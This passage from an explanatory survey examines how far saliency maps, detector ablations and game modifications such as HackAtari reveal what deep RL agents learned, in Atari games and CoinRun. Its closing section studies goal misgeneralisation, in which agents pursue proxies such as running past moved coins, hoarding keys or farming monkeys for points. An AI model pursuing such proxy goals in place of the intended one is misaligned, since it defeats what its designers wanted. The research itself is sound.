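In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball reach the top rows, and the tunnel appears bright in saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues tested the popular interpretation that the agent has learned to recognise a partial tunnel and aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the tunnel did not restore the original pattern.

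This refutes the idea that the bright patch marks a general concept of a tunnel. The agent may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in one particular place. The test measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may even aim at the shifted tunnels.

The next test used *Amidar*, a maze game in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. Since the game is deterministic, an agent could in principle use the score to track its place on a memorised route. The researchers changed only the displayed score, in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They ran each version 50 times and compared the first 1,000 steps.

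The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop varied. The brightness of the score hardly changed. For object saliency, which masks whole objects instead of small patches, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations were statistically insignificant, but their table shows that only the 0.04 correlation was insignificant. Their conclusion still holds, because even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

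How brightly the saliency map highlights the score is a poor guide to how the agent will behave when the score changes. The map did correctly show that the agent depended on the score, since changing only the score made it play worse. It is still unclear whether the agent used the score as a lookup table. It may just have been confused by numbers that never appeared at that point in the game during training.

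Finally, enemies in *Amidar* seemed to get brighter on the saliency maps when they came close, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no substantial correlation between an enemy's distance and its object saliency. Perturbation saliency correlated weakly with distance, between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies, so closer enemies were slightly brighter. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, this pattern mostly disappeared, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.13, only one of which differed significantly from zero.

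Something other than distance probably caused most of the weak pattern. The agent may still be good at avoiding enemies, because the test didn't count collisions. The three tests show that a plausible interpretation of a saliency map can easily be wrong, but they can't show how often this happens, because they cover only two games and one training algorithm, A2C.

### Randomising the network

Altering a game tests only one interpretation of one agent's saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already proposed a way to test a whole saliency method with little computation, by erasing what the network has learned and checking whether the maps change. If they don't, the method can't be explaining what the network learned.

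They did this to image classifiers in two ways. First, they progressively replaced the trained weights with random numbers, from the output layer back to the input, and computed a new map after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest unchanged. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

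Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from *guided backpropagation*, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM maps by guided backpropagation maps. Both guided methods produced maps that closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network.

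Some methods gave a mixed result. *Gradient times input* computes

$$E(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image and $S$ the score for a class. Wherever a pixel is zero, the map is zero too, whatever the network has learned. A handwritten digit on a black background therefore remains visible in the map of a random network. The signs of the values did change: once the researchers took account of them, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A person looking only at the brightness would miss this.

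Later researchers accepted the principle behind these checks but disputed the conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that in most of the test images the labelled object is the only prominent thing in view. The map for a trained network should highlight it, but the map for a random network may well do so too. They built tasks without this problem. In one, each image contained two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes more generally that a failed check reflects a particular combination of method, network and task.

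Passing the check may not mean much either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the usual measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the measured similarity. A method that produced pure static would pass easily. Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so anything the lower layers ignore should stay dark in a faithful map. When they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and watched the classifier's output, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients,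 the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation check.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the check to reinforcement learning. They tested five perturbation methods on agents that play four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each game. Most of the methods passed. The main exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps depended little on the output layer, which most directly determines the action. This happened because the method adds up changes in the scores of all actions, including those the agent would never choose. When Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action, the maps became far more dependent on the output layer. Painting patches black instead of blurring them made little difference.

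They also hid a frame, restored its pixels in order of salience, and measured how quickly the agent's output recovered, as Zuo and colleagues later did with *Super Mario Bros*. No method did well in every version of this test. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, the SARFA method scored 1.70 for the chosen action's advantage over the alternatives when hidden pixels were black, compared with 0.06 for random maps. When the hidden pixels were random noise, SARFA scored −0.74 and random maps −0.22. Retuning SARFA for noise improved its results with noise, but its results with black pixels fell to about the level of random maps. Researchers who claim that a saliency map is faithful therefore need to report how they hid the pixels.

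### The Pong agent that watches its opponent

*Pong* is a video game version of table tennis with two paddles that move up and down. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents can play it very well without tracking the ball.

The researchers had built an agent whose policy a person can read. It takes a list of objects and their positions, which in these experiments came from the game's memory, and computes relations such as the vertical distance between two objects. A decision tree then selects the action through a series of yes-or-no questions about those numbers. When the researchers followed the tree's path for one moment of play, the decision depended on the height of the agent's paddle relative to the opponent's, and very little on the ball.

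This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation above 0.99. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the readable agents and ordinary deep networks that had learned from the screen fell to the level of random play. They then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the readable agent again. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

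Nothing in the deep agents' saliency maps had suggested a problem. The maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which look like the right objects for a good player to watch. They weren't strictly wrong, since they did highlight the opponent's paddle, but a heatmap can't show that the agent uses one object as a substitute for another.

A decision-tree explanation revealed this shortcut before any behavioural test did, but the tree described a different agent. The evidence for the deep agents is behavioural, and it was fairly weak at first, because a screen without an opponent is unlike anything in training and could disrupt an agent for reasons other than the shortcut.

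A better test leaves the opponent on the screen. In the "lazy enemy" version of *Pong*, the opponent stands still after it returns the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it back. This misleads an agent that copies the opponent but should be no harder for one that follows the ball. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested six deep agents on this version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). A PPO agent's score fell from 18 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21, and four other agents also ended between −13 and −18. The sixth agent, trained with IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel, fell only from 9 to 6.

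These scores make the copying explanation much more credible, but they don't quite prove it because they don't show where the agent's paddle went. Plotting the paddle's height against the heights of the ball and the motionless opponent would show whether the explanation is right. The IMPALA result also shows that agents don't always learn the shortcut. That agent differed from most of the others in both its algorithm and its network, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

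### Making the games easier

Lazy-enemy *Pong* is one of more than 224 variations in HackAtari, a tool that alters Atari games by overwriting values in their memory as they run. Most of the variations make the game easier, because an agent that fails in an easier game probably never learned the skill that its score suggested, whereas failure in a harder game may be due to the difficulty.

The researchers tested agents on 17 games without retraining, running 30 episodes for each version. To check that the changes were simplifications, they recruited people online to play 15 of the games, each with one variation. (They give the number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places.) Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. The table shows typical scores for several games. DQN is an early deep reinforcement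 learning algorithm.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| *Boxing*: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
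| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

People did better in 13 of the 15 altered games. Even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of them, and the other deep agents generally lost more. Delfosse and colleagues measure this loss relative to an agent that acts at random:

$$\mathrm{PC}=\frac{(M_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})-(M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}}|}$$

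Here $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the random agent's score, each measured in both the altered and the original game. A random agent scores about −20.6 in both versions of *Pong*, so the PPO agent's margin over it falls from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of $(5.6-38.6)/38.6$, or −85%. The change for human players is +55%.

The human players were beginners, which the percentages don't show. Even after its score fell sharply, the PPO agent did about as well in lazy-enemy *Pong* as the humans had in the ordinary game. The humans also always played the altered version second, so some of their improvement may be due to practice. Another 15 minutes of play could plausibly explain their three-point gain in *Pong*, but it is less likely to explain their fivefold increase in *Kangaroo*. A group that played the original game twice would separate the effect of practice from the effect of changing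 the game.

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The drops in score are real, but they seem to have several causes. In *Boxing*, the agent may fail to recognise a red player as itself, which is a capability failure. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road, a score of zero would fit an agent that waits for a parked car to pass. In *Kangaroo*, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but the 2024 study had already found that punching monkeys earns more points and that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor to do it. Removing the monkeys therefore removes the agent's main source of reward. Such an agent had learned to do what earned it points, so the fault lies mainly with the reward function.

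Simplifying the agent's input solves only part of the problem. Instead of the full image, one PPO agent received masks showing where the objects were. It scored 96 in *Boxing* both before and after the colour change, and its score in lazy-enemy *Pong* fell only from 19 to 12. But its *Freeway* score dropped from 33 to 0 when the cars stopped.

### Using maps to decide what to test

Atrey and colleagues called saliency maps an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one, and their survey contains some good examples of exploration. Three of the surveyed claims had experimental support. Two came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected from their visualisations that agents were memorising. They added a pellet right beside the usual route of a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent, and the agent went past without eating it. They also inverted the formation of ships in *Space Invaders*, and the agent kept shooting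 from the left, which no longer worked. The third came from Rupprecht and colleagues, who suspected that a *Seaquest* agent didn't understand its oxygen gauge. They watched it play and found that it mostly died of suffocation. All three suspicions held up, although researchers are probably more likely to publish an experiment that confirms their idea.

The survey includes an early suspicion about *Pong*. In 2017, Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their agent's maps highlighted little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball", and suggested that it had overfitted to its particular opponent by learning a fixed series of moves that reliably wins a point. They did not test this with an experiment. Later studies exposed the same weakness by changing the opponent, though the mechanism was different.

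In 2025, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* offered a more systematic defence, replacing inspection by eye with a measurement. The researchers added up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of 50 frames and tracked each object's share during training. They trained ten *Breakout* agents with each of four algorithms. The bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency in DQN and a variant called QR-DQN, but only about 20% in A2C and PPO, even though PPO, A2C and QR-DQN reached similar scores. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at points during training, while the A2C and PPO agents were unaffected. Recolouring the score and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, harmed none of the agents. Three other saliency methods gave the same result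 about the bricks.

The same work includes a version of *Pong* with a second ball that earns no reward. The agents' saliency maps gave this ball some weight, and in trials where an agent could play only one of the two balls, it sometimes chose the unrewarded one. The saliency measurements therefore agreed with behaviour in a separate test, unlike the *Amidar* maps.

The *Breakout* result doesn't hold for every DQN agent. In HackAtari's version of *Breakout* with all-red bricks, PPO was again unaffected, going from 391 to 413, but so was the DQN agent, which went from 123 to 144. This DQN agent came from a different source and may have faced a different colour change, either of which could explain the disagreement. A saliency profile measured on one set of DQN agents is at most a reason to run the recolouring test on another.

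## A platform-game agent trained on few levels and on many

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the platform game *CoinRun* to measure how well agents cope with unseen levels. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. It dies if it hits an obstacle, and the coin is the only source of reward. The game builds each level from a number, the seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. This lets an experimenter easily vary how many different scenes an agent practises on, which is harder with an Atari game because it opens on much the same screen every time.

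In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on randomly generated levels of this game for about 2 billion steps. The trained agent finished more than 99% of levels. They worked out which parts of the network detect which objects and tested this by disabling some of those parts. Then they trained more agents, some on as few as 100 levels, to see what changed.

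### From a value estimate to object detectors

The network receives one image of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory of earlier frames. Two grey squares in the corner of the image show the character's speed. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each of nine actions, and a *value*, which estimates future reward. Since only the coin earns reward and the discount factor is 0.999, the value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, reduced a little if the coin is far away.

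Saliency maps usually trace an output back to pixels. Hilton and colleagues traced the value back to a hidden layer instead, the third of the network's five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and this one has 32 filters, or channels. If $a$ stands for the layer's activations and $F$ for the rest of the network up to the value, the attribution is

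$$a\odot\int_0^1\nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

This method, *integrated gradients*, gradually scales the layer's activations from zero to their actual values and adds up what each activation contributes along the way. The contributions sum to $F(a)-F(0)$, the difference in value between the real activations and a layer of zeros. Suppose the value rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2, the plain gradient is zero, so the activation's measured contribution is zero, while integrated gradients gives a contribution of 1, the full rise.

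That still leaves 32 numbers for every position in every image. To summarise them, the researchers collected a few thousand images from the agent's play and put the attributions in a table $X$, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* approximates $X$ as $WH$, where $W$ and $H$ are smaller tables without negative numbers. Each row of $H$ is a group of channels that tend to contribute together, and $W$ gives the strength of each group at each position. Because attributions can be negative, the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

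Most groups consisted almost entirely of one channel. By looking at the image patches where each group was strongest, Hilton and colleagues identified detectors for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and the character or enemies moving right. These labels are not exact, since the coin detector also responds to the speed square when the character is running right at full speed. The network's design also helped in identifying the detectors. An earlier version with 12 convolutional layers spread them over several layers, mixed in with features that were harder to interpret.

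### A hidden buzzsaw and an imaginary coin

In one of the agent's rare failures, the character jumps while a moving enemy covers a buzzsaw. The character drifts too far to the right, and by the time the saw comes back into view, a collision is unavoidable. The detectors work properly, but the agent fails because it has no memory of the saw that was visible a moment earlier. Hilton and colleagues picked this example by hand, and they add that unlucky random choices of action often contribute to such failures.

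The researchers also searched for steps where events went much better or worse than the value had predicted. On one step, the value rose from 95% to 98% because, according to the attributions, the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. On another, it dropped from 94% to 85% because the character, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, had triggered the buzzsaw detector. They call these errors hallucinations. Neither lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

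Attributions were less clear in unusual frames like these. In the buzzsaw case, most of the detectors had large positive and negative contributions at the same time, and the researchers have no good explanation why. The factorisation gives every frame equal weight, so rare frames, which most need explaining, have little influence on the groups. Painting over the yellow-brown shape and recomputing the value would test the imaginary-coin explanation more directly.

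Correlated objects also make attributions hard to interpret. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The total is the same, but the attributions are very different. A strong coin detector is therefore poor evidence that the agent is pursuing the coin. Langosco and colleagues later tested whether it was by moving the coin.

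### Blinding the agent

If a detector really is how the agent recognises buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other skills intact. A detector corresponds to a direction $v$ in the 32-dimensional space of channels. The matrix

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes whatever part of the activations lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Hilton and colleagues built $P$ into the weights of the next layer. As each detector is nearly a single channel, this amounts to cutting that channel's outgoing connections. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and counted failures by what the character had hit.

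| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw detector removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy detector removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

This is much better evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers used their explanation to predict a specific kind of failure, which then became 34 times as common. The result also shows that the detector influences the agent's actions, which the attributions alone could not show because they concerned only the value. Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on other abilities. That slightly understates the effect of the second edit, since collisions with right-moving enemies rose eightfold, but they point out that enemies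 can turn round, so the agent may have misjudged some of these while they were still moving left.

The last row shows that the explanation is incomplete. Removing the detector had only 39% of the effect of making saws invisible. Repeating the edit raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting saws. These must be in the same layer, because the researchers had removed the shortcuts that let signals skip layers in the usual design.

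In networks that keep those connections, a signal can bypass a damaged layer. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) disabled the entire last convolutional layer of a maze-solving agent. The agent still solved the mazes but needed more steps on average.

### From 100 levels to 100,000

In the second half of the study, Hilton and colleagues trained two agents on each of seven fixed sets of levels. Two of the researchers then judged eight features from each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They checked whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table gives averages over the two agents trained on each set.

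| Training levels | Training levels finished | Unseen levels finished | Features interpretable, rater 1 | Features interpretable, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 34% | 6% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 18% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 13% | 16% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 34% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 72% | 64% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 83% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 94% | 74% |

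The generalisation gap falls from 37 percentage points to 0.2, while the training score barely changes.

Even the worst agents had learned something that helped on new levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends comparing such scores with those of a random agent, which earned 3.28 points out of 10 on unseen *CoinRun* levels, or about one level in three. The comparison is rough because Keshari used a slightly different version of the game, from Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels. But it suggests that the 100-level agents succeeded about twice as often as a random agent would.

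The evidence on interpretability is weaker. At 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of a network's features interpretable, while the other judged only 8.75% of them interpretable. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on unseen levels rose by 11 points, but the average share of interpretable features fell from 20% to 14%. The increase in that share between 1,000 and 10,000 levels is large enough that both raters agree on it.

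Hilton and colleagues describe their results as mainly illustrative and admit several flaws. The raters were not fully blind, because they could guess at the number of levels from how smoothly the value rose. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which may have exaggerated it.

The scoring rule may be a bigger problem. A feature lost marks if background objects influenced the value, since the background shouldn't matter. But if an agent has memorised levels by their backgrounds, an attribution to the background is correct and fairly easy to understand. The rating therefore partly measures whether the agent uses sensible cues, so it would be surprising if it didn't rise with success on new levels.

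### What the 100-level agent memorised

In the agent trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly throughout a level, and the features that contributed to it responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network had memorised how many steps remained until the end of the level.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training would encourage this. They compare two levels of *Ninja*, another Procgen game, whose opening scenes differ only in their backgrounds. The right action is the same in both, but their agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the value at the start is 97.6% of the final reward in the shorter level and 95.1% in the longer one. To estimate these values accurately, the network has to recognise the level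 from its background. An agent trained on 200 levels predicted a value that rose almost linearly with each step, while one trained on 10,000 levels did not.

The policy doesn't need this information, but it usually shares most of its network with the value estimate. Raileanu and Fergus used separate networks for the policy and the value estimate, and trained the policy network to predict how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, a quantity that depends less on a level's length. Averaged over Procgen's 16 games, their agent scored 31% higher than PPO on training levels and 62% higher on unseen ones. The larger gain on unseen levels fits the idea that the value estimate had been pushing the policy towards memorisation.

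Later measurements mostly support this account. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then trained a linear probe to identify the current level from the network's activations. The probe was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The amount of information about the level in the activations also had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalisation gap across games and ways of choosing training levels.

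Garcin and colleagues build on an inequality that connects the two quantities:

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(L;\pi)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and $I(L;\pi)$ measures how much information the policy's output contains about which level the agent is in. The constant $D$ is 2 if returns lie between 0 and 1. Since $I$ cannot exceed $\ln|L|$, even an agent that identifies every level perfectly has a gap of at most 61 percentage points with 100 levels and 3 points with 100,000. The gaps that Hilton and colleagues found, 37 and 0.2 points, are well below these limits. However, suppressing information about the level doesn't reliably improve performance on new levels. In the 2024 experiments, the training scheme that reduced this information most had the smallest gap, but its agents scored worst on unseen levels.

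Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared shared and separate networks in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. The separate policy network held 20% less information about the level's identity than a shared network, and the separate value network held 35% more.

The *CoinRun* ratings may have missed sensible features in the 100-level network that affect only its actions. Hilton and colleagues found their features through attributions to the value, the output for which memorisation helps most. Running the same factorisation on attributions to the policy would show whether the network has such features.

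### The diversity hypothesis since 2020

From these experiments, Hilton and colleagues proposed the *diversity hypothesis*: interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level. In *CoinRun*, the levels might be colour patterns, objects and the rules of the game. Without diversity, a network can memorise instead of learning general features, which are the ones people can recognise. Diversity is not sufficient by itself, since a feature must also be useful for the task, but the researchers expect it to be enough in most cases.

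*CoinRun* randomises where objects go, but it has only a handful of object images and a few fixed rules. This fits the finding that only the object-detecting layer was easy to interpret. That finding was also one of the observations that suggested the hypothesis, so it can't count as an independent test.

One experiment went against the hypothesis, which Hilton and colleagues themselves called "highly unproven". They retrained the agent with randomly generated pictures for the objects, which should have made the low-level features more interpretable. But when they tried to produce images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, a technique that works well on image classifiers, they still got only shapeless clouds of colour. They suggest that diversity matters only relative to what the task requires, and that *CoinRun* requires little visual skill. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis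 hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance how much diversity a task needs.

It still is, as no one seems to have repeated the main experiment with more raters or a stricter procedure. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines five kinds of *CoinRun* agent, but trains all of them on 10 levels, so it can't show the effect of diversity. Sparse autoencoders, now a common tool for splitting activations into recurring features, have rarely been used on game-playing agents. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, tried one on an agent with a simple task and found some interpretable features and many that never activated.

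The closest support comes from robotics. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* reports that fine-tuning VLAs on small robot datasets disproportionately strengthens memorised features, whereas larger and more varied datasets appear to promote general ones. In its interventions, amplifying individual general features changed the robot's behaviour in ways that matched their apparent meaning, across tasks and scenes. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes the measures used to distinguish general features from memorised ones, including the share of episodes in which a feature activates and how long it stays active. These measures are less subjective than the *CoinRun* ratings, but they assess whether a feature is general, and the hypothesis is about whether people can interpret it.

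Automated scoring could replace the two raters, but *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from language models with random weights can score about as well as features from trained ones. A larger version of the *CoinRun* experiment would therefore need an untrained network as a control, for the same reason that Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights when they tested saliency maps.

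## Agents that pursue the wrong target when training cues separate

The coin in *CoinRun* is always at the far right, so an agent that finishes nearly every level may just be running right. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels and then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers also tested the agent published by Hilton and colleagues, which ran past the coin too, even though its network contains a clear coin detector.

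### When a failure counts as pursuing a goal

A low return alone can't identify goal misgeneralisation, so Langosco and colleagues define it formally by comparing two explanations of the agent's *trajectory* $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$. The second is that it is a "device", a fixed rule $d$ that maps observations to actions without pursuing anything.

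There are many possible goals and many possible rules, so the definition averages over both:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce this trajectory, and $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is how plausible $R$ is before observing the agent. The device terms are defined the same way. Langosco and colleagues call the two sums the agent mixture and the device mixture. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in new scenes and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The goals that the policy might be pursuing can then be ranked by their individual terms in the agent mixture.

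The researchers checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where the possible goals were the accessible squares. For paths that led straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the negative logarithm of the probability (lower means a better explanation) was 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, which left a probability of only 7% that an agent had produced them. The definition classified both cases correctly, but the researchers had scripted the paths to be clear examples. They judged the *CoinRun* agents by watching them instead, because in a game like that the calculation quickly becomes intractable and it is hard to say in advance which goals are plausible.

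Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new scene. They provisionally count it as capable if a little extra tuning would make it achieve that goal. An agent that cannot recognise a coin that isn't beside a wall, but runs competently to the end of the level, would meet the definition from Langosco and colleagues. Whether it meets the stricter definition depends on how quickly it could learn to reach such coins.

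Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation has two necessary conditions. First, the training scenes must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new ones, since an agent that has only memorised sequences of actions will fail at everything. Second, there must be a *proxy*, another goal that coincides with the intended one in training but not in the new scenes. These conditions don't guarantee the failure, which also depends on whether the proxy is easier for the agent to learn than the intended goal.

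In the game *Keys and Chests*, the proxy goal of collecting keys may be easier to learn because it provides more frequent feedback. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

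### Coins collected by accident

An agent that always runs right will touch many coins by accident, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin in the same random positions. Their agents hit the real coin more often than this baseline, so they may not have ignored the coin entirely.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They trained with ten random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. When the coin could be anywhere in the level, the agents' average reward was nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible. This is good evidence that the agents were not steering towards the coin, because making it invisible leaves their other skills intact.

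Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared their trained *CoinRun* agent with a cruder baseline, a policy that chose at random between moving right and jumping or dropping to the right. In 50,000 levels with moved coins, the trained agent got the coin 59.1% of the time and the random policy 55.5%. The trained agent had also learned to avoid monsters, and surviving longer may explain the difference of 3.6 percentage points.

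### The actor and the critic follow different cues

An agent that runs to the end of a level could be following one of at least two proxies, "move right" or "move to the wall". Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's policy, or *actor*, and its value estimate, or *critic*, separately to find out which proxy the agent had learned. The critic guides the actor's training, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

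Across 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had apparently learned to associate reward with the end of the level.

Gradient saliency maps of the critic's output were consistent with this, highlighting the end wall at least as much as the coin. Buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value, so the researchers used only the size of each attribution, not its sign. They also say the maps don't rule out that the coin matters somewhat. The comparison of images is better evidence because it measures how the value changes when the coin is absent.

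They then made the end wall permeable. An agent that was pursuing the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. In a typical episode, the critic's output peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, but the agent kept running.

This mismatch limits what a saliency map of the critic can explain, because explaining an action requires at least a map of the actor's output. Someone who looked only at the bright wall might predict that the agent would stop there, and would be wrong every time. The same limit applies to the coin detector that Hilton and colleagues found through attributions to the value function.

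The permeable wall test is less conclusive about the actor's own goal. In training, the episode ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to learn to stay at a wall. A policy that approaches walls might therefore run through a permeable one. Starting the agent to the right of the permeable wall would be a useful further test, because a policy that heads for the wall should then turn left.

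Some policies are simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains an agent called SYMPOL, whose policy is a small decision tree, to reach a goal in a grid world with lava. The tree solved the single training layout, but its decision rules showed that it hadn't learned the task in general. Moving the goal and the lava confirmed this, and retraining on random layouts fixed the problem. The paper calls the failure goal misgeneralisation, but the agent got stuck when the layout changed, which looks more like a capability failure.

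### Separating the cues during training

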